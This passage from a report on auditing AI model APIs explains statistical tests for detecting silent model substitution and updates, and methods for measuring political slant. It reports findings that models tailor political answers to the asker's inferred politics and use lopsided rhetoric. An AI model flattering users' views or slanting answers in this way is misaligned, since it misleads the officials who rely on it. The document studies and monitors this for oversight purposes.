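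The easiest way for a provider to evade these tests is to mix answers from the original model with answers from the altered one. When only a fifth of the answers came from a quantised model, Model Equality Testing detected the change about as often as it raises false alarms. Cai and colleagues found log-probabilities much more sensitive than text, but a provider can stop supplying them. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method works reliably against a determined adversary. An institution that worries mainly about unannounced updates faces an easier problem, since a vendor that changes a model for ordinary reasons isn't trying to fool the test.

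### Allowing for honest differences

Tests can also raise false alarms about honest providers. A provider may serve a model at a slightly different temperature, penalise repeated words or add a default system prompt. Each of these changes shifts the answers, so a test that compares them with a single reference copy will flag them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore test whether any legitimate way of serving the model could have produced the answers. Their approach relies on the observation that an honest setting shifts all the answers together, while mixing in a cheaper model adds individual answers that look out of place.

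The test starts with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. A token to which the reference copy gave a probability of 90% has a surprisal of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a surprisal of 6.9. For each answer, the auditor adds up how far the surprisal of each token exceeds what the copy would expect at that point, and divides by the typical size of such deviations:

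z(T) = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, Hₜ its expected value and σₜ² its variance, all computed at temperature T. An ordinary answer has a z near zero.

Next, the auditor finds the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's z values closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that legitimate settings cause. Finally, the auditor counts the outliers, which are answers whose z is still above 3, and compares the count with a threshold. The auditor sets this threshold by running the reference copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the highest outlier count. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, for example, an endpoint fails if more than 7 of 200 answers are outliers.

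Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, below the 10% limit they had set. Without the repetition penalties among the legitimate settings, the test would have wrongly flagged the developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. The table gives the test's power when one request in ten goes to a closely related model.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Longest answer | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
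|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 30 tokens | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 400 tokens | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 400 tokens | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B | 30 tokens | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B | 400 tokens | 100% | 100% |

With 200 requests, the test had a median power of 99% across all 16 combinations tested. It cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. However, the zero in the third row reflects a real gap in detection. The test caught that substitute at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from it.

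Mei and colleagues also recalibrated the two older tests to tolerate the same honest settings. With 200 requests, neither detected any of the 10% substitutions. This makes the 2024 failures of 11 Llama endpoints somewhat harder to interpret. The endpoints did differ from Meta's weights, but some may have differed only because of a repetition penalty. However, an endpoint whose provider openly adds its own system prompt failed API-TAIL in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, so a test can tolerate honest settings and still detect a vendor's added instructions.

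API-TAIL and the rank test both need the model's weights, so a ministry can use them on Qwen or Llama rented from a cloud company, but not on GPT or Claude. For those models, it must watch for changes over time instead.

### Tracking log-probabilities

If an API returns log-probabilities, a change is easy to spot and costs almost nothing to look for. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Along with the token, the API returns the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. These wobble slightly from one request to the next, so the auditor collects several replies from each period, averages the log-probability of each candidate, and computes

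S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

where āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are candidate *i*'s averages in the earlier and the later period, and *n* is the number of candidates. If a candidate is missing from a reply, the auditor fills in the lowest value that the reply contains. Shuffling the replies between periods gives the p-value, as in Model Equality Testing.

A single meaningless letter, such as "x", sent as a prompt can reveal an update to how a model writes, for example, medical advice. This works because training and quantisation usually adjust nearly all the weights at once, and the reply to "x" depends on the same weights as every other reply.

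To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a set of 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models. They compared methods by ROC AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning and reached an AUC of 0.92, against 0.67 for Model Equality Testing with the same number of samples per prompt. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly queries for log-probability tracking cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

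At that price, Chauvin and colleagues could check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability. They asked some of the companies about earlier alarms. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

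None of the 37 was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, even though OpenAI's system_fingerprint codes rotate constantly. For example, log-probability tracking found no change in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o between June and December 2025. The study of the codes covers a later period, and the alarm was deliberately strict, requiring a jump of 12 standard deviations between one day's average and the next. Still, the result suggests that much of the rotation has little effect on the answers.

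The method's future looks poor. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities, and GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 3 models don't return them. In September 2025, OpenAI also began refusing OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1, which ruled out the one-token query there.

### Border inputs

Several of the same researchers then got nearly the same sensitivity from text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more next tokens are almost tied.

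Suppose only two tokens, A and B, have a realistic chance of coming next, and A's score is ahead of B's by a gap *d*. The temperature formula then simplifies to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

Suppose answers A and B have exactly tied scores, and an update puts A ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the share of A rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an auditor would need over 300,000 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the change. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update raises the share of A from 50% to 99.995%, and a handful of answers is enough. If A was already ahead by 1, the model at the low temperature picks A practically every time before and after the update, so the auditor can't detect the update with that prompt.

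More generally, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one answer is p(1 − p)(Δ/T)², where *p* is the probability of A, Δ is the change in the gap, and T is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter as T shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove this for models in general and describe it as a phase transition. The result holds even if the auditor knows nothing about the weights.

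Computers store token scores with limited precision, so two nearly equal scores often round to the same value, a tie that would almost never occur in exact arithmetic. Small rounding differences between batches then decide which token ranks highest.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends thousands of very short prompts, each three times, at the lowest temperature the API allows, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. A prompt with two equally likely answers is kept with probability 1 − 2 × (½)³, or 75%. Sending each prompt twice would miss half of these prompts, and sending it four times would waste requests unless more than three quarters of all prompts were border inputs. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times to record which tokens the model produces.

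To check for a change, the auditor samples the border inputs again. The simplest rule compares the two sets of tokens and reports a change if either set contains a token that the other lacks. If *k* tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm on one prompt is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

where n₁ is the number of reference samples and n₂ the number of new ones. A false alarm can happen only if one of the samples happens to miss a token. If the model has changed, the probability of overlooking it is at most p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂, where p₁ is the share of the old tokens that the new model can still produce, and p₂ is the share of the new tokens that the old model could produce.

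### A worked example with two tied tokens

Suppose a model answers a border input "Yes" or "No" with equal probability. Fifty reference samples will almost certainly contain both answers. If an update then makes the model always answer "Yes", every later check will detect the change because "No" no longer appears. The probability of missing the update is at most (½)⁵⁰.

The test can report a change when the model hasn't changed. If a check consists of three samples, all three will match by chance a quarter of the time, as three coin tosses would, and the test will raise a false alarm. For *n* samples the false-alarm rate is 2 × (½)ⁿ.

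| Samples per check | False-alarm rate | False alarms a year, daily checks | False alarms a year, hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 91 | 2,190 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 23 | 548 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.7 | 17 |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.0007 | 0.02 |

An agency that checks every hour runs 8,760 checks a year, so a false alarm rate of 0.2% with ten samples per check would produce about 17 false alarms a year. With twenty samples per check, the agency could expect one in about 60 years. It could instead take ten samples and draw another ten only after an alarm. If it acts only when both batches give the alarm, it can expect one false alarm in about 30 years, using about half as many samples as it would by always taking twenty.

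These figures assume the two answers are equally likely. If 80% of the model's answers are "Yes", all ten samples will be the same in 11% of checks, and hourly checks of twenty samples would still give about 100 false alarms a year. The test therefore works best with border inputs whose reference samples split almost evenly.

For their own monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues needed only three samples per check because they combined five border inputs. For each input, they measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the old and new shares of each token. When two tokens are equally likely, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. The average over five inputs can reach 0.5 by chance only if every input gives three identical answers, which has a probability of about 0.1%.

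### B3IT on test and in the field

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The next-best text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 at $67 a year and 0.61 at $2.20.

Chauvin and colleagues then searched 131 commercial endpoints for border inputs and found at least one on 78% of them. Border inputs from one model were almost useless on another, as one would expect from inputs so sensitive. An auditor therefore has to search again each time the model changes.

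In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. One was Together AI's endpoint for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The company's public changelog confirms that it redirected that name to a different model, Ministral-3-14B, on 29 January 2026. Two other endpoints served the same DeepSeek model from two other companies. Together AI had redirected that model a few days earlier, so these companies may have made a similar swap.

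Nobody outside the companies knows whether anything changed in the remaining five cases. If all eight were real changes, an endpoint in this group changed about 2.4 times a year on average, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different endpoints and used different alarm criteria.

### Limits on the models that officials use

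Nearly all of this evidence comes from cheap models. For the survey of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues dropped any whose average price exceeded $0.50 per million tokens, while GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens. The candidates for the monitoring trial did include a few closed models, all of them now old. The researchers found plenty of border inputs on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 through the vendors' own APIs. They found none on Gemini 3 Flash in 15,000 requests, and none on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they reached it through Amazon's cloud.

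A more basic obstacle is that customers can't lower the temperature, T, on GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash. A near-tie's advantage comes entirely from dividing by a very small T, so on these models a border input is no more informative than any other evenly split question.

Hidden reasoning is also an obstacle for B3IT, which looks at the first word the model generates. In a reasoning model, that is the first word of its reasoning. The method failed on two of OpenAI's open-weight models on Amazon's cloud because the service doesn't show that text. An auditor could use the first word of the final answer instead, but by then the model has made hundreds or thousands of random choices, and their randomness may hide the effect of a small shift in the weights.

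Rotating configurations make it hard to establish the normal pattern. If an auditor collects all the reference samples in one afternoon, they may reflect only one group of servers, and the test will raise an alarm when requests start going to another. It is better to collect them over a couple of weeks and at different times of day, and to ignore any alarm that doesn't last. However, ignoring brief alarms means missing short-lived changes, and a rule that waits four days would have missed the May 2025 instruction to Grok.

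Border inputs are also poor at catching changes that affect only some requests, such as Anthropic's routing fault. If a change breaks the tie between two tokens on 16% of requests, the split moves from 50:50 to 58:42. Both tokens still appear, so a check with ten samples detects the change less than 0.5% of the time.

For the leading closed models, the remaining option is to compare whole answers with the endpoint's own past answers, at whatever settings the vendor imposes. Model Equality Testing can do this. At GPT-6 Astra's price, and with a thousand tokens per answer, 250 answers would cost $12.50, or $650 a year for a weekly check, which most agencies could afford. However, Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on models that answer without reasoning first, so it may not be as high here.

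### From canary query to full audit

Even a correct alarm doesn't show what changed in the served configuration or whether the change matters. One of the 37 cases in the log-probability study involved a change that no official would have noticed. The probabilities had stayed the same and only the text of the tokens had changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that splits text into tokens.

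Official records may not settle the matter either. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model in a vendor's compliance documents may not be the one customers are using. A task-specific audit, which asks questions like those officials ask and measures slant in the answers, would show whether a change matters, but it costs too much to run every day. DailyBench, a project that put standard benchmark questions to five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

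An agency can sensibly use cheap canary queries to decide when to run an expensive full audit, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest for log-probability tracking. On the day it approves a model, the agency runs the full audit and stores every prompt, answer, setting and scoring rule. Over the next two weeks, it collects reference answers to the canary queries. After that, it sends the canaries every hour or every day, both to the vendor's API and through the tool that its officials use.

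Border inputs are the most sensitive canaries where the API allows a low temperature, but the agency has to replace them after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a fixed set of natural-language prompts for every model. The agency doesn't have to search for these prompts and can keep using them after a change, so it can compare this month's change with last year's. A mixture that includes some ordinary policy questions seems best, because those questions are harder for a vendor to recognise as a test and an official can read the answers.

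When a canary signals a change, the agency first repeats the query to rule out chance. If the signal persists, the agency checks the vendor's release notes, asks the vendor what changed, and reruns the stored audit with the same prompts, settings and scoring rules. Given how Lambda and Nebius responded, it should rerun the audit without waiting for the vendor's reply. If the results match the earlier ones, officials can keep using the model, and the agency collects new reference answers for its canaries. If they differ, the agency can show the vendor two sets of answers to identical questions, which are far better evidence than a shift in the reply to "x".

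False alarms matter more in this arrangement because each one triggers an expensive audit. Suppose the stored audit sends each of 500 prompts to the model 20 times and costs $500. With ten samples an hour and no repeat check, the 17 false alarms a year would waste $8,500, many times the cost of the canaries.

The agency should also rerun the audit on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, even if the canaries have shown no change, because a vendor could add an instruction that takes effect only when a user mentions a particular country. The replies to "x" would then stay the same.

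## What political slant is and how it is measured

The stored audit that an agency reruns after an alarm scores answers for slant, so the agency must first define slant. A model is slanted if it systematically treats comparable sides, actors or options differently and the facts of the case do not justify the difference. One lopsided answer does not count as slant, because the next answer to the same question might lean the other way. It is also not slant if a model is harsher about a general who seized power than about an elected president, because the two cases aren't comparable.

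To put this as a formula, take *n* pairs of prompts in which only the side differs, and give each answer a score *s*, such as how favourable it is to the side named. Then

Slant = (1/n) Σₖ [sₖ(A) − sₖ(B) − jₖ]

where jₖ is the difference in score that the facts justify for pair *k*. Most audits choose pairs for which they believe *j* is zero, and then check whether the average difference is too large to be chance. Much of the argument over political bias in AI is really an argument about *j*.

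### Four hard cases

Suppose one party claims that the measles vaccine causes autism and another denies it. A model that rejects the claim treats the parties unequally, but the evidence supports the difference. The model is slanted only if it would criticize an equally weak claim from the other party less. An auditor can test this by finding such a claim and giving it to the model. On questions where specialists disagree, such as how a higher minimum wage affects jobs, nobody knows *j*, and an auditor who assumes a value for it lets their own opinion affect the measurement.

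A refusal given to only one side is usually slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how GPT-5.5 responded to separate requests to criticise Islam and Christianity. The model declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and criticised particular laws, governments and extremist movements instead. For Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm and attributed most of them to the religion and its institutions. Either answer would be defensible alone, and one pair is weak evidence of slant, but the same difference across dozens of topics would be slant. Refusing both requests would be unhelpful but not slanted. Refusing only one would not be slant either if that request asked for something worse, such as a libel.

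False balance is harder to see because the two sides get equal space. If a briefing gives three paragraphs to a well-supported estimate of a policy's cost and three to a lobby group's figure with no published method, the model has applied a lower standard of evidence to one side. In the formula, the scores are equal but *j* is not zero. An audit that rewards only symmetry would give this briefing its highest rating.

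The last case is a model that states its political opinions openly. Phan and colleagues argue that a strong opinion isn't necessarily bias. Someone who dislikes all animals equally, for example, isn't biased against cats. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) is stricter and counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own. A model that openly prefers a carbon tax to subsidies when the facts don't settle the choice is treating comparable options unequally, which is slant under the definition used here. This kind of slant is relatively harmless because an official can see the preference and discount it.

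Some researchers doubt that a neutral model is possible. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) points out that an opinion halfway between left and right is itself a political position, and recommends approximating neutrality instead. Comparing pairs of cases avoids part of this problem, because the auditor doesn't need to know where the political centre is. The auditor still has to judge which cases are comparable, and people with different politics will disagree about some of them.

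### Covert bias

A model can avoid taking any position and still favour a side. Phan and colleagues call this covert political bias and list 38 techniques through which it works. A model might add caveats to only one side's claims, or demand stronger proof for them. It might quote one side's experts and the other side's most embarrassing supporters. It can also slant a summary through the order in which it presents the facts. Mentioning a speech's warm reception before its controversial claims leaves a different impression from the reverse order.

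To measure this, they built 50 pairs of topics with similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asked models to argue for and against each. Another model, GPT-5.5, then graded the answers in two ways. For sentiment consistency, it compared the two answers and judged whether their rhetoric showed no, slight or frequent bias. For helpfulness consistency, it judged how fully each answer did what the prompt asked. A model that hedges everything can do well on sentiment consistency but fails on helpfulness consistency, and one that writes whatever propaganda the user requests does the reverse.

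The last column of the table comes from a different test. It uses a set of paired requests, published by Anthropic, to check whether a model helps both sides or declines both.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
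| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

GPT-5.5 scored 90% for helping both sides but only 38% for using the same rhetoric about them, so an agency that checks only for refusals could miss most of the slant. A pair with slight bias earns partial credit, so the 38% doesn't mean that 62% of pairs were biased. Despite its name, helpfulness consistency is an average over single answers, so a model that fully helps the left and always refuses the right would get the same score as one that half-helps everybody.

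The last row shows the effect of training a small model on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding helpful answers that fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. The training used the same list of techniques as the first test, so some of the gain on that test may come from learning the test itself. The rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's requests is better evidence, because their wording differs substantially from the training prompts. The result also suggests that a vendor can change a model's slant with fairly little training, presumably in either direction.

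### Political questionnaires

The most familiar method is to give a model a political quiz written for people. The most widely used quiz, the Political Compass, has 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed", each with four answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The answers place the respondent on an economic axis and a social one. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), 25 of the 26 models that Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* fell in the left-libertarian quarter.

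Such a score depends partly on which statements the quiz contains. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified the 62 statements and found that agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 of them and the left-wing answer to 20. The other six have no clear political direction. With one point for "agree", a respondent who agreed with everything would score

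(36 − 20) / 62 = +0.26

on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). This matters because language models tend to say yes, as *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. On this quiz the tendency pushes scores to the right, so it can't explain why models score on the left. On a quiz with more left-wing statements, it could make a neutral model look left-wing.

A score near zero is also ambiguous, because a model that answers at random will score close to the centre. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) proposes that the smallest models may score as centrists because they barely respond to the content of the statements. Some models won't answer. After its June 2023 update, for example, GPT-4 usually didn't answer opinion poll questions.

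The biggest weakness of political quizzes is that officials don't ask models to choose from fixed answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites a 2024 finding by Röttger and colleagues that models answer differently in open-ended conversation. A quiz score also doesn't predict how a model handles other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues also had their models label news articles by political leaning, and the models often called neutral articles left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of "far left" content but only 2.0% of "far right" content.

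Questionnaires are cheap and easy to repeat, so they are useful for comparisons over time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. A quiz based on a country's own politics also suits its government better than an American quiz does. In early 2026, Danish researchers tested chatbots with statements from Denmark's candidate tests, which help voters compare candidates' views. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports their conclusion that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice.

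### Votes in parliament

Parliaments supply thousands of political statements that no researcher selected, along with a record of how each party voted on them. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They removed the persuasive introductions and asked models to vote for or against what remained. The models agreed most with left-wing and green parties in all three countries, and least with the far right.

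The researchers used expert ratings of each party's economic and cultural position to place language models and parties on the same scales. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the language models' votes. In the Netherlands, this placed the language models near the middle on economics. On culture, they were close to the Christian Democrats and well away from the progressive parties, which fits poorly with the paper's general description of the models as culturally progressive.

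Votes are an imperfect measure of belief because parties sometimes vote tactically, to support a coalition or embarrass a government. If a model tends to answer yes, its answers will also be closest to the votes of whichever parties support the most motions, whatever their politics.

A second experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing each model with itself. The researchers presented the same motion with no party named, then again as a motion from each party in turn. For party *x*, they computed

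EBI(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ [R(x, i) − R(–, i)] × 100%

where R is 1 if the model votes for motion *i* and 0 if it votes against, and the dash means that no party was named. Suppose a model supports 1,200 of 2,000 motions when they are anonymous and 1,100 when it is told that they come from a right-wing party. The index is −5%. A general tendency to say yes appears in both terms and largely cancels out.

Most of the models became less supportive when the motion came from a conservative or far-right party, and GPT-4o mini did so strongly in all three countries. Because the text was identical, this shift fits the definition of slant more closely than a position on a map does. The index can still miss changes that offset each other, since a model that switches 50 votes in each direction scores zero. The models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were also small or old, so an agency should use the method but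 not rely on the results.

### Ratings by users

Another approach is to ask people whether an answer seems slanted. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models questions on 30 political topics and showed Americans pairs of answers without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people. Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

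When raters from different parties agree, the result is harder to dismiss as partisan complaint. But people may also perceive an accurate answer as slanted when the facts suit one side, so the method measures *s* and leaves *j* to the reader. Raters also can't notice that an answer omits a study they have never heard of, so the method is weakest on the omissions that matter most in a policy briefing.

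The researchers also found that a simple instruction to be neutral reduced perceived slant, particularly among Republicans. An agency can add such an instruction to its own system prompt, but it should check how else it affects the model's responses. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell by about the same amount.

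### Paired prompts

Paired prompts are the most direct way to apply the definition. The auditor writes two prompts that are identical except for the side, party or country named, collects several answers to each, and scores the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. Each pair's difference in score is one observation. Suppose 150 pairs give an average difference of 0.2 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 1/√150, or about 0.08, so the average is roughly 2.4 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 2% of the time.

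The comparison is valid only if the pairs match. A model that praises Reagan's economic record more than Obama's may be slanted, or it may be responding to differences between the records. Changing only the label on an invented case, as with the steel subsidy from France or Brazil, avoids this problem but makes the prompts less realistic. A sensible audit uses both kinds of pair and reports their results separately.

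The auditor should also keep the sign of each difference. A model that favours the left in 40 pairs and the right in 41 is erratic, while one that favours the left in all 81 is slanted. A score that counts only unequal pairs would be the same for both.

### The vendors' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports such a score. Anthropic sent six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the two answers in each pair showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. If the scores are shares of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on about 81 pairs. The published results don't include how many of those failures favoured each side.

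Because a model might grade its rivals unfairly, Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. They disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. High agreement doesn't show that the graders are right, and Westwood and colleagues found that language models are poor at predicting whether people will see another model's answer as biased.

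Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its own chat service, which includes instructions to be even-handed. API customers supply their own system prompts, so the 94% score may not apply to them. Scores may also change between versions. Anthropic reported 96% for Grok 4, but Phan and colleagues later scored Grok 4.3 at 53% on Anthropic's public set of requests. The new version, a different system prompt or a different grader could each account for some of the gap. Anthropic still tests for political bias at each release, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has a section on it.

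OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". One of its own models graded every answer from 0 to 1 on five faults, including one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals and language that inflames the user's view. The worst average score was 0.138, for the older model o3, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones.

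OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. For example, if one response in a thousand concerned politics (an invented rate), up to 10% of the political responses could be biased. OpenAI graded each answer by itself, which makes it hard to see whether opposing views receive equal scrutiny. It also left out web search, so its figures don't cover slant in the choice of sources.

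### How the answer depends on who asks

Unlike both vendors, who varied the politics of the question, Törnberg and Schimmel varied only the person asking it. They collected 30,990 responses in April 2026 from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Their questions came from a 25-question Pew Research Center quiz, 1,540 items from Pew's surveys of Americans, and the Political Compass.

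For the survey items, they measured whether a model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. With K ordered options, the distance between the model and a party is

W = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ |F_model(k) − F_party(k)|

where F(k) is the share of answers that fall in the first *k* options, and the sum runs from 1 to K − 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a survey asks whether the government spends too little, about the right amount or too much. Democrats split 60:30:10 and Republicans 20:30:50. A model that answers "too little" is at a distance of (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25 from Democrats and (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65 from Republicans, so the item counts as closer to Democrats.

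When given no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. They were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of the survey items and on 70–77% of the 500 items that divide the parties most. The researchers then added one sentence before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Asker named in the prompt | Items closer to Democrats (500 items) | Models think the asker wants the Democratic answer (30 items) |
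|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

For the conservative asker, the share of items on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest. On the Political Compass, GPT-5 went from −1.07 to +0.47, and only GPT-4o stayed left of centre. The progressive asker had much less effect. Measured by distance, the models moved 0.081 towards Republicans for the conservative asker and 0.010 towards Democrats for the progressive one, which gives the paper's headline ratio of eight to one.

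The asymmetry is real, since all six models show it, but the ratio is unstable because its denominator is so small. When the researchers averaged four runs, the progressive sentence had no average effect on the distance from Democrats. Measured by share of items, the shift to the right was only about three to four times the shift to the left. Some asymmetry is also expected, because a model that already gives the Democratic answer three quarters of the time has little room to move further in that direction.

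Törnberg and Schimmel propose that the models respond to the usual audit prompt as if it came from someone who expects a left-wing answer. The last column of the table supports this. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or someone similar. They therefore regard a model's political bias as a response profile, a set of scores for different askers. A standard audit reports only the score for an unnamed person who sends multiple-choice questions.

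The models may have taken "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to play the part of one. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) discusses this distinction between telling a model who the user is and telling it who to be. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that role-playing probably explains some of the shift, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. A smaller version of the same pattern appeared when the asker claimed only to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or at its progressive counterpart, the Center for American Progress.

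### What remains of the baseline lean

People who give no sign of their politics still get nearly the same left-leaning answers as an auditor does. On the 30 most divisive items, the researchers also introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree filling in a survey. The student made almost no difference. The other two moved answers away from Democrats by about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican.

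The evidence that models treat the default asker as left-wing is also weaker than the 75% suggests. When the models rated that asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, very close to the midpoint of 4. The models may choose the Democratic answer because they predict that most people want it, or they may be reporting their own answer as the asker's preference.

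So the model does lean when answering an unidentified user, but that lean is a poor guide to how it will answer someone whose politics it can guess. The study covers only American politics, and its party benchmarks come from surveys from 2017 to 2021. *Framing the Narrative* cites similar evidence from Brazil, where many models moved towards whichever ideology the user declared.

OpenAI's finding and Törnberg and Schimmel's can both be true, although they seem opposed, because the two studies varied different things. OpenAI changed the wording of the question and found that strongly charged liberal questions distorted its models' answers more than charged conservative ones. Törnberg and Schimmel changed the identity of the person asking. A model could respond strongly to both angry liberal language and a calm conservative introduction, and testing for one effect won't detect the other.

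### Testing with the office's own prompts

A published bias score measures how a model answers someone who probably doesn't resemble a government office's staff. Officials reveal a lot about themselves in ordinary use. The system prompt may name the ministry, an email pasted into the request may include a minister's name and party, and a chat account may store earlier conversations. A request to improve a draft speech also contains many political arguments, and *Framing the Narrative* cites work showing that models shift towards the political arguments a user supplies.

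The agency should therefore run its paired prompts through the tool its officials use, with the same system prompt, documents and kind of account, and repeat them for several roles. It might use 40 typical tasks, two sides for each, and four roles: a career analyst, the offices of a left-wing and a right-wing minister, and no stated role. Ten answers to each combination would make 3,200 answers, which would cost about $160 at GPT-6 Astra's price, assuming a thousand tokens per answer.

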